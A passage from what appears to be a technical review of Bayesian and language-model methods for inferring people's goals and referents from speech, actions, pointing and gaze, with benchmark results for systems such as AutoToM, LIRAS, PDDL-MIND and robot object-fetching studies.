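H is the entropy of the answer, n is the number of mental variables, and α is the penalty for each variable. If the score is below a threshold, AutoToM adds whichever variable raises it most. If no variable helps enough, it includes an earlier event.

In one example, a florist called Kavya sees some fresh roses. A monkey damages them without her knowledge, and she starts arranging them in a bouquet. The question is whether she believes they are fresh. AutoToM starts with the state of the roses, what Kavya observed and what she believes, and gives each answer a probability of 0.5. The entropy is 0.693 and the penalty for the variables is 0.04, so the score is −0.733, just below the threshold of −0.693. AutoToM then adds her goal and her action. A florist who wants a beautiful bouquet wouldn't use roses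 she knew were damaged, so Kavya's action suggests that she thinks they are fresh.

The score rises with certainty, whether or not the answer is right. With a penalty of 0.04, AutoToM accepts an answer to a two-way question once its probability reaches about 64%, so an overconfident language model could end the search too early. Zhang and colleagues report that AutoToM sometimes misses a relevant variable and that its likelihoods can be inaccurate when several hypotheses are similar.

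AutoToM, using GPT-4o, averaged 80.9% on five benchmarks, compared with 63.4% for GPT-4o alone. A version in which people specified the variables scored 82.7%, so automating that choice lowered accuracy by only 1.8 points. The benchmarks differ in whether the evidence includes speech. MMToM-QA has 600 questions about someone searching a home for objects, and the evidence is the person's actions. AutoToM scored 75.5% on it, compared with 44.0% for GPT-4o alone.

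### Speakers who may be misleading

The MuMA-ToM benchmark, which Shi and colleagues introduced in 2024, includes both speech and actions. Its 900 questions are about people in simulated homes who may help or mislead each other. They cover what a person believes, whether a speaker means to help or hinder, and what one person thinks another wants.

According to *UserHarness* (2026), an utterance in these scenes can change the beliefs of anyone who hears it and is also an action that reveals the speaker's aim. A message that guides the listener to the right place suggests that the speaker wants to help, while one that sends them away from it suggests the opposite.

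This reasoning works only if the speaker knows where the object is. In an example with invented numbers, Ana tells Ben that the crisps are in the fridge when they are in a cupboard, and the prior probability that she wants to hinder him is 20%. If she has just looked in the cupboard, she might say "fridge" with probability 0.6 if she wants to hinder him and 0.02 if she wants to help. The probability that she wants to hinder him then rises to 88%. If she has never seen the crisps, she might guess "fridge" with probability 0.3 either way, and the probability stays at 20%. Whether she looked in the cupboard therefore affects what Ben can infer from her words, even though looking isn't hostile in itself.

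AutoToM scored 81.4% on MuMA-ToM, compared with 63.6% for GPT-4o alone and 93.5% for people. LIMP, a Bayesian method that Shi and colleagues built for such scenes, scored 76.6%. AutoToM can therefore use speech by the people it observes. In their ablation tests, Zhang and colleagues removed parts of the method but didn't remove the words or the actions, so their results don't show how much each kind of evidence contributed to the score.

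### LIRAS writes the planning problem

AutoToM uses a language model to estimate how likely an action is. Ying and colleagues (2025) instead have a language model write a planning problem and a Bayesian program compute the probabilities. They call this method Language-Informed Rational Agent Synthesis (LIRAS).

The language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, reads a puzzle's instructions and writes the puzzle's rules in PDDL. It also describes the agent's possible goals and beliefs, the possible costs of its actions, and what it can see. It then identifies the object in each square of the images, and LIRAS reconstructs the agent's moves from the changes between images. If the code doesn't run, the language model tries again. An extended version of SIPS then computes the posterior.

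The researchers compared LIRAS with human judgments on three kinds of task. In the first, a student walks around a campus looking for a food truck, and the observer judges what the student wants and believes. In the second, an astronaut crosses different terrains to collect packages, and the observer judges how hard each terrain is to cross and how valuable each package is. The third uses Doors, Keys & Gems, with several changes to the rules. The table shows correlations with people's average judgments. In the last column, Gemini had the same written description of the problem but answered directly, without the Bayesian program.

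| | LIRAS | OpenAI o3 alone | LIRAS without Bayesian inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food trucks, beliefs | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.03 |
| Food trucks, desires | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.19 |
| Astronaut, value of packages | 0.87 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Astronaut, cost of terrain | 0.75 | 0.80 | −0.08 |
| Gems, ordinary rules | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| Gems, two keys per door | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.42 |
| Gems, reusable keys | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
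| Gems, keys for doors of another colour | 0.74 | 0.79 | −0.11 |
| Gems, two players | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.53 |

The last column is the best evidence for the Bayesian step, because Gemini 2.0 Flash did much worse without it even though the rules were already written out. But it is a small model, and the researchers didn't give o3 the same descriptions. On its own, o3 scored higher than LIRAS on three of the nine measures, though the confidence intervals overlap.

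The puzzle with reusable keys shows that reading the rules helps LIRAS infer goals as people do. In one animation, the player walks past the nearer blue keys towards one at the top right. If each key works only once, people favour gem B, because a player who wanted any other gem would have gone for the nearer keys. If keys are reusable, the key at the top right can open both doors on the way to gem A, and people think A and B are about equally likely. LIRAS made the same adjustment, but the other models mostly still favoured gem B.

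The language in these tests describes the puzzle, and the observed agent doesn't speak. LIRAS therefore generates the rules that people write by hand for a system like CLIPS, but it doesn't generate a model of speech. It also needs a list of the available actions and explicit rules, such as a ban on walking through buildings. It reads images square by square, which wouldn't work on a photograph of a kitchen.

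### A small model that steers a large one

A large language model knows a lot about homes but may be a poor judge of how likely a particular action is. Fine-tuning can help, but it is expensive and hard to get right for a very large model. Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, fine-tune a small model and use it to adjust the large one:

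P(a) ∝ P_large(a) · P_tuned(a) / P_untuned(a)

All three probabilities are for the same action, given the situation and a possible goal and belief. The fraction measures how much fine-tuning changed the small model's estimate. Suppose that, for a person who wants wine, the large model estimates a probability of 0.3 for opening the cabinet and 0.7 for opening the basket. If fine-tuning raised the small model's estimate for the cabinet from 0.4 to 0.6, the adjusted probability for the cabinet is 0.49. Ordinary inverse planning then uses the adjusted probability as the likelihood.

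The researchers fine-tuned the small model on 1,000 simulated videos from VirtualHome and tested the method on MMToM-QA. These are the scores with Llama 3.1 models, whose names give their size in billions of parameters.

| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 8B, untuned | 65.2% |
| 8B, fine-tuned | 75.7% |
| 405B, untuned | 69.4% |
| 70B, fine-tuned directly | 71.9% |
| 70B, steered by the tuned 8B | 79.4% |
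| 405B, steered by the tuned 8B | 81.3% |

The best earlier method in the comparison scored 76.7%, and people who had both the video and the text scored 93.0%. Fine-tuning the 8B model added about 10 points, and using it to steer the 405B model added almost six more points. The steered model scored about 80% when the researchers moved the stories to unfamiliar settings such as outer space or a medieval castle.

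The evidence is the person's actions and the state of the home, not speech. The same calculation could in principle score utterances too. It needs token probabilities from all three models, so it suits models with downloadable weights.

### Proposing goals and filtering them

These methods consider only a few possible goals at once, so the true goal has to be among them. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with a version of SIPS, a particle filter, for large numbers of goals. This version bases its new particles on what the person has achieved so far.

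Suppose someone is spelling a word with lettered blocks and has put "o" and "w" together. The program might propose "crow", "tower" and "power". If the person then skips a nearby "p" to fetch a "t", "power" loses most of its probability.

A hundred random proposals from 800 words would usually miss the true one, but if the letters so far raise the chance of proposing it to 5% per draw, 100 draws miss it only 0.6% of the time. The first few letters can be misleading, though, and inverse planning can't infer a goal that the program hasn't proposed. This version, too, uses only actions.

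*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar filter to habits. A language model takes someone's moves around a gridworld and writes short Python programs that might produce the same behaviour, such as "move up if possible, otherwise down". Bayes' rule gives more weight to the programs that predict the person's moves. Replacing unlikely programs with new ones improved early predictions when the initial set was small, but helped less when it was larger.

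This method, ROTE, predicted the moves of human players significantly better than AutoToM and about as well as other people did, though people were better at predicting some purposeful tasks, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner. ROTE doesn't use speech or infer a goal. It can predict that someone will keep walking the same route, but an assistant also needs to know what the route is for to suggest a shorter one.

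### Whether a strong model needs the Bayesian step

All these methods add components to a language model, and a stronger model might not need them. If models fail mainly because they lose track of events, a reliable record of what happened could be enough. Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026) test this idea in *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* with a program called PDDL-MIND.

A language model turns the story into a starting state and a list of actions. An ordinary program then applies the actions in order and ignores any that the rules don't allow. It records where everything is, who has seen each object and who has heard each remark. The language model reads this record and answers the question without computing any likelihoods.

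| | MMToM-QA | MuMA-ToM |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, reasoning step by step | 61.4% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4o with PDDL-MIND | 88.3% | 88.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning step by step | 69.4% | 58.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with PDDL-MIND | 90.9% | 88.6% |

With GPT-4o, PDDL-MIND beat AutoToM on both benchmarks, even when compared with the 83.0% on MMToM-QA that Yi and colleagues cite for AutoToM, which is higher than the figure in AutoToM's early version. PDDL-MIND also needs only three calls to the language model per question. Scores for GPT-4o alone vary more between papers. Yi and colleagues' figures differ from those in the AutoToM paper by about 20 points, higher on one benchmark and lower on the other, so small differences between papers mean little.

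PDDL-MIND still needs hand-written rules, however. Yi and colleagues wrote a small set covering seven actions, including asking and telling. When GPT-4o wrote the rules instead, the scores fell to 74.9% and 78.9%.

The remaining mistakes also suggest a use for inverse planning. Yi and colleagues examined 40 wrong answers and found that in 27 of them the record was correct but the reasoning was not. In one, Karen opens a microwave, sees some crisps and leaves them. GPT-4o concluded that she was looking for crisps. Inverse planning would treat her leaving them as strong evidence that she wasn't, because someone who wanted crisps would probably have taken them.

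These results seem to conflict with those for LIRAS, where a written description without Bayesian inference helped very little. But the studies used different models and different tests. Yi and colleagues used multiple-choice questions with one right answer, while Ying and colleagues compared the model's probabilities with people's. A model can choose the right goal and still assign it far too high a probability, which matters for an assistant that has to allow for several goals.

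Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, do very well on classic tests. de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, found that GPT-5 and several other models were nearly perfect at questions about false beliefs, lies and sarcasm. But on two pairs of altered stories, every model scored zero, except that GPT-5 got half marks on one pair. These tests barely involve inferring goals from actions, so neither result is strong evidence of how well the models would do as assistants.

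### Inferring a goal while helping

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, test unaided models in a more relevant setting, where a helper has to act while the person is still working. They also train small models to do the inference in a single step. During training, a model proposes several goals g with probabilities q and earns the reward

R = Σ q(g) · log(P(a | g) · P(g)) − Σ q(g) · log q(g)

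The first sum is larger when the model favors goals that are plausible and explain the person's actions. The second is the entropy, which discourages the model from committing to one goal too early. Suppose there are two goals, and prior times likelihood is 0.04 for one and 0.01 for the other. The reward is highest, at −3.00, when the model gives them 80% and 20%, as Bayes' rule does. Giving the first goal 100% earns −3.22, and so does giving each 50%. Training doesn't require labels for the true goals, but it does need a planner or another language model to estimate the likelihoods.

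The next table shows how much sooner the person finished with a helper, in a gridworld and a simulated home. The large models ran with reasoning turned off so they could respond in real time.

| | Gridworld | Household |
|---|---|---|
| Small model before training | 1.4% | 2.3% |
| Small model after training | 23.0% | 19.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.0% | 9.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.0% | 17.7% |

The small models are 4-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, and the one used in the gridworld accepts images. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash did not help in the gridworld because their guesses about the goal kept changing, so the helper kept turning around. In the household, Gemini 3 Flash did almost as well as the trained model. When 12 real people each did four household tasks, Gemini made them 23.4% faster and the trained model made them 19.7% faster, a difference that was not statistically significant.

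Bayes' rule was therefore a useful training target, but the household results don't show that a strong model needs it. The small model benefited from tracking uncertainty. Its household speedup fell from 19.1% to 10.3% when Zhang and colleagues trained it to give only one goal, and to 5.2% when they removed the entropy term. The helper learned only from actions, so these tests don't show how well the models would also use a spoken request.

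### Preferences that people show but don't state

*Inferring the Unspoken* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) combines words with actions, and its results include models from 2026. A model is given three demonstrations of how someone does household tasks, then a vague instruction, such as "Prepare an apple", in a new scene. The demonstrations contain several habits, and the model must infer which one applies. The main tests cover rules about how to handle things and where to put them, and rules about the order of tasks.

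Some models received written logs of the demonstrations, so they did not have to recognise actions on video. The table shows how often each model named the right preference.

| | Handling and placement | Order of tasks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, from logs | 92.5% | 78.0% | 85.3% |
| GPT-5.5, no demonstrations | 82.0% | 18.7% | 50.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, from logs | 89.9% | 76.9% | 83.4% |
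| Gemini 3.1 Pro, from video | 63.3% | 52.1% | 57.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, no demonstrations | 31.9% | 14.3% | 23.1% |

GPT-5.5 could guess most of the handling and placement rules without seeing the person, presumably because many people keep the same things in the same places. Task order is a better test of learning from behaviour, and demonstrations raised the model's score on it from 19% to 78%.

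Xu and colleagues attribute the lower scores from video mainly to the difficulty of turning visual input into a general rule. That is plausible, but they didn't give Gemini the logs or GPT-5.5 the videos, so some of the gap could come from differences between the models.

They also counted the steps a model would have to add, remove or change to match the correct plan. For handling and placement, where the correct plan has about 16 steps, GPT-5.5 was off by 6.1 steps when it planned straight from the logs. The error fell to 2.4 when it stated the preference first and to 0.1 when the researchers gave it the preference, so inferring the preference was the main difficulty. For the order of tasks, where plans have about 36 steps, the errors in the same three conditions were 21.9, 12.5 and 9.8, so planning remained difficult even when the researchers gave the model the preference.

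Stating the preference first resembles FISER's step of predicting the object before acting, and it helped without explicit use of Bayes' rule. But, as in FISER, the planner acts on a single interpretation. If the demonstrations fit both "wash fruit before cutting it" and "wash everything before cutting it", and the model writes down only the first rule, the robot may leave a carrot unwashed. A posterior over both rules would let the robot wash the carrot whenever doing so takes little effort.

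## Combining speech with pointing and gaze in robots

A robot working beside someone can also learn from movements that don't advance the task, such as pointing at a cup or glancing at it. These movements help most with words like "that" and "there", which a listener can't interpret without knowing what the speaker has in mind.

Research on combining speech with pointing goes back at least to *Put-That-There* (Bolt, 1980). The user sat facing a wall-sized screen at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wearing a magnetic sensor on one wrist, and pointed to move a white cross on the screen. A speech recogniser with a vocabulary of 120 words accepted sentences of up to five words. When the user said "Put that there", the program used the position of the cross at the word "that" to identify the shape, and its position at "there" to find where the shape should go. The user could pause before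 "there", because the program did not act until the word was spoken.

In this design, the words determine when the program reads the pointing, and the program then treats that reading as correct. It cannot weigh an uncertain word against a steady pointing gesture. In *Put-that-there*, Bolt, Schmandt and Hulteen assume that speech recognition will never be completely accurate, and their system could ask the user about ambiguous input.

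### A belief updated 14 times a second

*Interpreting Multimodal Referring Expressions in Real Time* (Whitney, Eldon and colleagues, 2016) describes a Bayes filter that keeps a probability for every object on the table and updates it as new evidence arrives. A depth camera tracks the speaker's arms, and a speech recogniser passes on each word as it is recognised.

Every update has two steps. The program first allows for the chance that the person has moved on to another object:

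prior(x) = Σ P(x | x′) · belief(x′)

Here x is the object the person means now, and the sum runs over every object x′ they could have meant a moment ago. The program then multiplies this by the likelihood of what it has just observed:

belief(x) ∝ prior(x) · P(left arm | x) · P(right arm | x) · P(words | x)

For each arm, the likelihood depends on the angle θ between the forearm and the direction of the object:

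P(arm | x) ∝ exp(−θ² / 2σ²)

Whitney and colleagues set σ, the expected error in pointing, to 1 radian, or about 57 degrees. If an arm is too far from every object, the program gives all the objects the same likelihood, so crossing one's arms or scratching one's nose doesn't change its belief. For speech, it multiplies the probabilities of the separate words, ignoring their order. Silence also leaves the belief unchanged.

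Suppose a blue bowl, a metal bowl and a spoon are on the table, and each is equally likely at first to be the object the person means. The person says "bowl" and holds an arm out for one second, which gives 14 readings. The angles and word probabilities below are invented, and the example ignores the small chance that the person switches to a different object.

| | Blue bowl | Metal bowl | Spoon |
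|---|---|---|---|
| Angle from the arm, in radians | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Likelihood of one arm reading | 0.995 | 0.882 | 0.980 |
| Likelihood of 14 readings | 0.932 | 0.174 | 0.756 |
| Likelihood of the word "bowl" | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| Posterior from the arm alone | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.41 |
| Posterior from the word alone | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 |
| Posterior from both | 0.82 | 0.15 | 0.03 |

The arm can't distinguish the blue bowl from the spoon beside it, and the word fits both bowls equally well, but together they favour the blue bowl. With such a large σ, one arm reading is very weak evidence, but the probability of the blue bowl passes 70% after eight readings, or just over half a second.

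This accumulation is also a weakness, because the formula treats each reading as new evidence even though 14 readings of a still arm share the same error. If a camera error makes the arm seem to point 0.1 radians from the wrong bowl and 0.5 from the right one, two seconds of pointing produce odds of 29 to 1 for the wrong bowl. Whitney and colleagues saw this kind of error when their tracking software placed the person's skeleton slightly too high, so the arm seemed to point at the object behind the intended one.

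The model includes a small chance at each update that the person has switched objects, so that the program can recover from old evidence. The reported probability of staying with the same object is 0.9995, and the reported loss of confidence without new evidence is about 10% per second. At 14 updates a second, though, a probability of 0.9995 gives a loss of only 0.7%. A 10% loss would need a probability of about 0.9925, so one of the reported figures is probably wrong.

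### Accuracy with and without words

Thirteen people tested the filter in five trials each. They stood in front of four objects about a foot apart, and the researchers used a laser pointer to show them which one to ask for. By the end of a request, the filter identified the right object 46% of the time from speech alone, 80% from pointing alone and 91% from both, compared with 25% for random guessing.

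Speech alone did badly mainly because many people said things like "Hand me that" while pointing. For one person who mixed speech and pointing more evenly, the program was right 45.5% of the time from pointing alone, 42.2% from speech alone, and 85.7% from both. The researchers had expected phrases such as "that spoon", which narrow the choice without settling it, but most people described the object completely or not at all. The study therefore hardly tested the case in the table, where each signal supplies half the answer.

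In a second test, a robot handed over an object once the probability that the person wanted it passed 70%. In 40 trials, the robot's first choice was right 80% of the time, though in some of these the person had to ask again before it responded. When it understood the first request, it began to move an average of 1.2 seconds after the person finished speaking, and sometimes before. The word list had only 16 entries, and the researchers added common recognition errors by hand, such as "bull" for "bowl".

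### When to ask "this one?"

The 2016 robot could only wait when it was unsure. In 2017, Whitney, Rosen and colleagues, in *Reducing Errors in Object-Fetching Interactions through Social Feedback*, let it also point at an item and ask "this one?" They model the choice between asking, waiting and picking up an item as a POMDP. The robot earns 10 points for picking up the right item and loses 12.5 for picking up a wrong one, 6 for asking a question and 1 for waiting.

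These numbers determine how sure the robot has to be before it picks up an item. Suppose only two items are possible and the likelier one has probability p. Picking it up is worth 10p − 12.5(1 − p) points on average. If people always answered correctly, asking first would be worth 10 − 6 = 4 points, because a "no" would identify the other item. Asking is therefore better than picking when p is below about 73%. Waiting can be better than both if the person is likely to point or speak again anyway. To compare the options, the program samples ten possible responses to each action and looks two actions ahead, so it can account for the value of an answer, which the planning rule in CLIPS cannot.

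Sixteen people each made 54 requests for one of six items: two identical bowls, two identical markers and two identical spoons. For half of the people, the items were 45 cm apart and easy to distinguish by pointing. The others stood over three metres away, with the items 15 cm apart. Each person used a robot that never asked questions, one that always asked at least one, and one that decided whether to ask.

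When the items were close together, the robot that decided when to ask questions was 11.1% more accurate than the one that never asked and about a second faster than the one that always asked. When the items were far apart, all three were right more than 97% of the time, and the robot that decided when to ask was 3.3 seconds faster than the one that always asked. The robot that never asked sometimes got stuck in this easier layout because the person didn't realise it was waiting for more evidence.

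Asking every time didn't give the best accuracy even with the items close together, although the difference there was not statistically significant. The speech recogniser sometimes transcribed "yes" as "hand", so each extra question added a chance of error. In the model, 99% of recognised yes-or-no words were expected to be truthful answers, and the probability of recognising no such word was only 5%.

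The follow-up also changed the measure of pointing direction to the line from the head to the wrist, instead of from the elbow to the wrist, and cut σ to 0.15 radians. With that σ, a single reading in the example above would favour the blue bowl over the metal one by about 200 to 1, compared with 1.1 to 1 before. The weight given to pointing relative to speech therefore depends heavily on σ, which the researchers tuned in pilot studies.

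### Why gaze is harder to use

People usually point on purpose, and they often hold the gesture while they speak, but their eyes keep moving. Someone asking for a cup may also look at the robot, the edge of the table and whatever they plan to pick up next. A program that gave every glance as much weight as a pointing gesture would often infer the wrong goal.

Speakers also tend to look at an object only briefly, almost a second before they name it. By the time they say "apple" in "put the apple on the plate", their eyes may already be on the plate. Bolt's method, which reads the position when the word arrives, would then pick the wrong place.

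Measuring gaze adds errors. A camera across the room can follow a person's head more easily than their eyes. Eye-tracking glasses are more precise, but they have to fit well, and the robot has to match what the person sees to its own view from elsewhere in the room.

### Gaze written out as text

In *SemanticScanpath*, Menendez, Gienger and colleagues (2025) use a language model to work out which glances matter. Their program lists the objects a person looked at and for how long, and gives the model this list as text with the spoken request. If two objects are close together, an entry can name both. In the prompt, the researchers state that people usually look longer and more often at what they mean, and instruct the model to ask if it is unsure. They used a preview version of GPT-4 Turbo from early 2024.

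Seven of the researchers' coworkers each made six requests at a table with five objects. The results table shows how often the model listed the objects they needed. In both conditions, the model could look up which objects were present.

| Request | Objects needed | Speech only | Speech and gaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Can you help me with this?" | Cereal box and large bowl | 0% | 92% |
| "Could you pass me that bottle?" | Milk | 78% | 100% |
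| "Can I also have some sugar?" | Small bowl | 0% | 56% |
| "I'm thirsty, can I have a drink?" | Cola, not Cola Zero | 9% | 86% |
| "Could you use this glass?" | Red glass | 18% | 100% |
| "I'd like to have some ice cubes with it." | Bowl | 5% | 77% |

Gaze clearly helped, and most of these tasks required it because the words alone didn't determine the answer. The exception was the bottle, because the person had mentioned cereal and milk was the obvious choice. Sugar and ice were hard because the robot couldn't see what the bowls contained, so the model had to connect a request for sugar, for example, with a look at a bowl.

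Accuracy averaged 85% over the six requests with the full list and 72% without the durations. Shuffling the order of the glances lowered it only to 84%. The model evidently relied on what people looked at and for how long, and made little use of when they looked. It could hardly have used when they looked, because the written list doesn't match the glances to individual words.

The test conditions also favoured the method. The program used head direction instead of eye direction, and participants practised looking at objects as if pointing with their noses. If they missed the target completely, they had to repeat the request. Menendez and colleagues combined the recordings into 343 conversations for each of the two scenes, so all the test cases come from seven people. When the model was wrong, people had usually spent more time looking at other objects.

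### Choosing the right moment

*FAM-HRI* (Lai, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to decide which moments of a person's gaze to examine, rather than what the gaze means. The person wears glasses that record their voice, their eyes and the scene in front of them. Speech recognition gives each word a start and end time. GPT-4o takes the sentence and returns the kind of object to look for and when the person was probably looking at it. For "please put the apple there on the table", it selects the times of "apple" and "there".

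A formula then chooses among the objects of that kind. It picks the object i that minimises

Σ exp(α(n − N)) · ‖gaze_n − position_i‖

where the sum runs over the gaze points in the selected period, numbered from 0 to N. The last term is the distance from each gaze point to the object in the image. The exponential gives later points more weight, but α never exceeds 0.65, which keeps the last point to less than half of the total.

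Thirty-two people in Germany and Singapore completed ten trials of each of four tasks. The system picked the correct pawn from nine similar ones, 15 cm apart, in 96% of trials. It succeeded in 100% of tasks with one step, 100% of tasks with several steps, and 94% of tasks in which a later step depended on an earlier one. Code as Policies, which uses only language, scored 36% on the pawns and 84% on the tasks with dependent steps. GIRAF, which combines speech with hand gestures, scored 94% and 91% on the same tasks.

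Lai and colleagues didn't test their own system without gaze. The language-only systems differ from it in other ways, and their users would have to give the row and column of a pawn. Their system's narrow lead over GIRAF suggests that gaze can work about as well as pointing, which matters for people who can't easily move their arms. Causes of failure included loose glasses and speech recognition errors.

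FAM-HRI's fixation rule can also select the wrong moment. *EDITH* (2026) compares it with a method that uses a vision-language model, which takes in both images and text, to choose the relevant moments from the video. The fixation rule often selected the wrong frame because the person's eyes had already moved on by the time they said the word. If there are two apples and the person is already looking at the plate when they say "apple", the distance formula picks the apple nearer the plate. Giving later gaze points more weight makes this error worse. The vision-language model chose better frames and completed more of the tasks.

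### Adding the person's own view

In all these tests, the objects were in front of both the person and the robot. At home, a person may ask for something that the robot can't see. For the HEIR dataset, Zhang and colleagues recorded 17 participants making requests, both from the robot's viewpoint and, through eye-tracking glasses, from the participants' own. The researchers told participants to look at the relevant objects and places, and an operator controlled the robot.

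The researchers then gave four open-weight models different parts of the recordings. The table shows how often each model correctly described where the requested objects were.

| | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.8 27B | Muse Glimmer 30B | InternVL3.5 38B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words only | 20% | 22% | 19% | 30% |
| Words and robot's view | 55% | 54% | 51% | 43% |
| With person's view added | 71% | 62% | 63% | 56% |
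| With a mark at the centre of that view | 71% | 67% | 66% | 57% |
| With measured gaze instead | 78% | 73% | 75% | 59% |

The mark at the centre is an important control because a camera on someone's head already points roughly where they are looking, so a model might do well by assuming the person means whatever is in the middle. Measured gaze improved on this assumption by 6 to 9 percentage points for three of the models, but by only 2 for InternVL. The person's camera view mattered more than their measured gaze, adding 8 to 16 points over the robot's view alone.

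Zhang and colleagues also describe errors a real robot made without this information. One participant said "bring me that thing" with a glasses case and a bottle of water on the same table, and the robot took the wrong one. In another case, one doll was on the sofa and another was on a cabinet, both behind the robot. Without gaze, the model chose the sofa in four of six attempts and the cabinet in two, but with gaze it consistently made the correct choice, the sofa.

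The robot had to carry out requests as well as understand them. The complete system, which used gaze, fulfilled five of 27 requests (18.5%). The robot completed 81% of separate navigation steps, and the same arm controller completed 68% of separate pick-and-place tasks. At those rates, if failures were independent, a robot that always understood the request would still fulfill only about 31% of requests with two steps of each kind.

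All the recordings come from one furnished room, and the test sessions used the same room with the furniture moved. The gains from gaze might differ in a home the models had no examples from, although the four models in the table weren't trained on HEIR. Glances might also be less useful when people haven't been told where to look.

### Formulas or language models

The two approaches give a robot different information about its uncertainty. A Bayes filter produces a probability for each object, which the robot can use to decide whether a question is worth asking. The 2016 robot acted when an object's probability passed 70%, and its first choice was right 80% of the time, which is consistent with roughly calibrated probabilities. But 40 trials with one threshold are weak evidence of calibration, and the probabilities depend on how long the person holds out an arm.

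The language model in SemanticScanpath gave no probabilities, and its questions did not reliably indicate errors. For "Can you help me with this?", it asked a question in nearly every reply but chose the wrong objects in only 29% of cases across all versions of the test. Many of these questions were about the task, such as whether the person wanted help preparing cereal. For sugar and ice, more than 60% of the replies with questions followed a wrong inference, so questions were a better sign of error there. FAM-HRI's distance formula always returns the nearest object, even if another is almost as close.

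The filter also responds faster. It updated 14 times a second on a desktop computer from the mid-2010s and could revise its estimate halfway through a sentence. The language models in FAM-HRI took 1.6 seconds per command on average and 4.2 seconds at worst. Lai and colleagues' reported interaction times must leave out this delay, since the shortest is 1.3 seconds. Newer models may be faster, but a system that waits for the whole sentence still can't respond to a correction until the person has stopped talking.

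Filters and language models fail in different ways when one signal is noisy. An unknown word doesn't change a filter's estimate, because the word is equally improbable for every object, and the filter can still use evidence from the arm. But if "bowl" is misrecognized as "spoon", the filter adds strong evidence for the spoon. A language model can use context to discount an error, as when SemanticScanpath ignored stray glances at objects that didn't fit the request. But without the list of objects on the table, SemanticScanpath's accuracy on sugar and ice fell by about 11 points, partly because the model proposed objects that weren't there.

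Designers can also feed gaze directly into the network that controls the robot. *Gaze2Act* (2026) marks the object a person is looking at in the robot's camera image and uses the mark to guide the robot's movements. This worked better than language alone on a humanoid robot, but it assumes that the person is looking at what they want. The network does not separately estimate how reliable the gaze is, even though a person's eyes can drift.

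Explicit formulas usually treat the signals as independent once the object is fixed, although people who say "that one" are much more likely to point than people who say "the silver spoon". *LEGS-POMDP* (2026) acknowledges this limitation in its method for a robot that searches for objects. The method adds the weighted logarithms of the two likelihoods, so a designer can reduce the influence of a less reliable signal. The robot found the object in 89% of simulated searches on average, more than with either signal alone.

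*MIGU* (Lu, Xiao and Hsu, 2026) combines the two approaches. A vision-language model uses the request to produce a prior over the objects and places in the scene. A geometric formula gives the likelihood from the line between the person's eye and fingertip, allowing for errors in the measured direction and depth. The robot uses the product of the two to decide whether to act or ask. The system did better than every alternative tested on real-world requests, and tests with parts of it removed supported the use of explicit uncertainty. Dividing the work this way makes sense because a language model can interpret a phrase like "something to drink from", while an error in an angle is easy to describe with a formula.

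### From an object to a goal

Most of these systems infer a referent, which is a smaller target than a goal. A robot that knows which mug someone means may still not know whether they want to drink from it or wash it. The missing link is the probability of needing each object for each goal:

P(g | u, a) ∝ P(g) · Σ P(x | g) · P(u | x) · P(a | x)

Here u is the request, a is the pointing or gaze, and the sum runs over the objects x. Suppose someone is equally likely to be making cereal or a smoothie and asks for either milk or juice. They ask for milk 80% of the time when making cereal and 40% of the time when making a smoothie. Even if the robot is certain they mean the milk, the probability of cereal rises only from 50% to 67%.

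Conversely, knowing what someone is making helps identify the object they mean. Whitney and colleagues tested a simple version of this idea in 2016 with a simulated kitchen of 70 ingredients. Their program learned from 42,212 online recipes which ingredients tend to follow one another, and used this as the prior for the next request. People online typed 1,640 requests, and the researchers simulated the pointing.

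| | No recipe knowledge | Knowing the previous ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing at a group of three, no words | 23% | 43% |
| Ambiguous request, no pointing | 48% | 53% |
| Ambiguous request, pointing at a group of three | 74% | 78% |
| Clear request, pointing at a group of three | 95% | 96% |

The recipes helped most when the other evidence was weak. One person wrote "get me the soy sauce it is next to the garlic", which matched both ingredients because the program ignored word order. A version that used only how common each ingredient was chose garlic, while the version that used the previous ingredient, coconut milk, chose soy sauce.

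HEIR shows a similar effect with real requests. Gemma 4 predicted exactly the right sequence of navigation and handling steps for 76% of requests. This rose to 81% when it received its own interpretations of the person's earlier requests, and to 83% when it received the correct interpretations. Muse Glimmer and InternVL scored slightly lower when given their own earlier interpretations, which contained more mistakes. Neither the recipe program nor these models kept a probability for the dish or the household job behind the requests.

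## How much weight words should get when actions contradict them

When someone points at a cup and says "that one", the gesture and the words may each be vague, but they rarely disagree. At other times, people say one thing and do another. In a Bayesian model, the weight of each clue follows from the assumed reliability of its source, so no separate rule is needed for which to believe.

For words, the assumption can take this form:

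P(u | g) = r · S(u | g) + (1 − r) · N(u)

Here r is the probability that the person's words reflect their goal. S(u | g) is the probability that a sincere speaker with goal g would say u, and N(u) is the probability that someone would say u regardless of their goal, perhaps to be polite. N(u) is the same for every goal, so it makes the likelihoods under different goals more similar.

Suppose goals A and B are equally likely beforehand. A sincere speaker would say these words with probability 0.9 under A and 0.1 under B, and N(u) is 0.5. The person's actions favor B, with a likelihood of 0.2 under A and 0.8 under B.

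| Reliability r | Likelihood of the words under A | Likelihood of the words under B | Posterior of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.69 |
| 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.37 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.20 |

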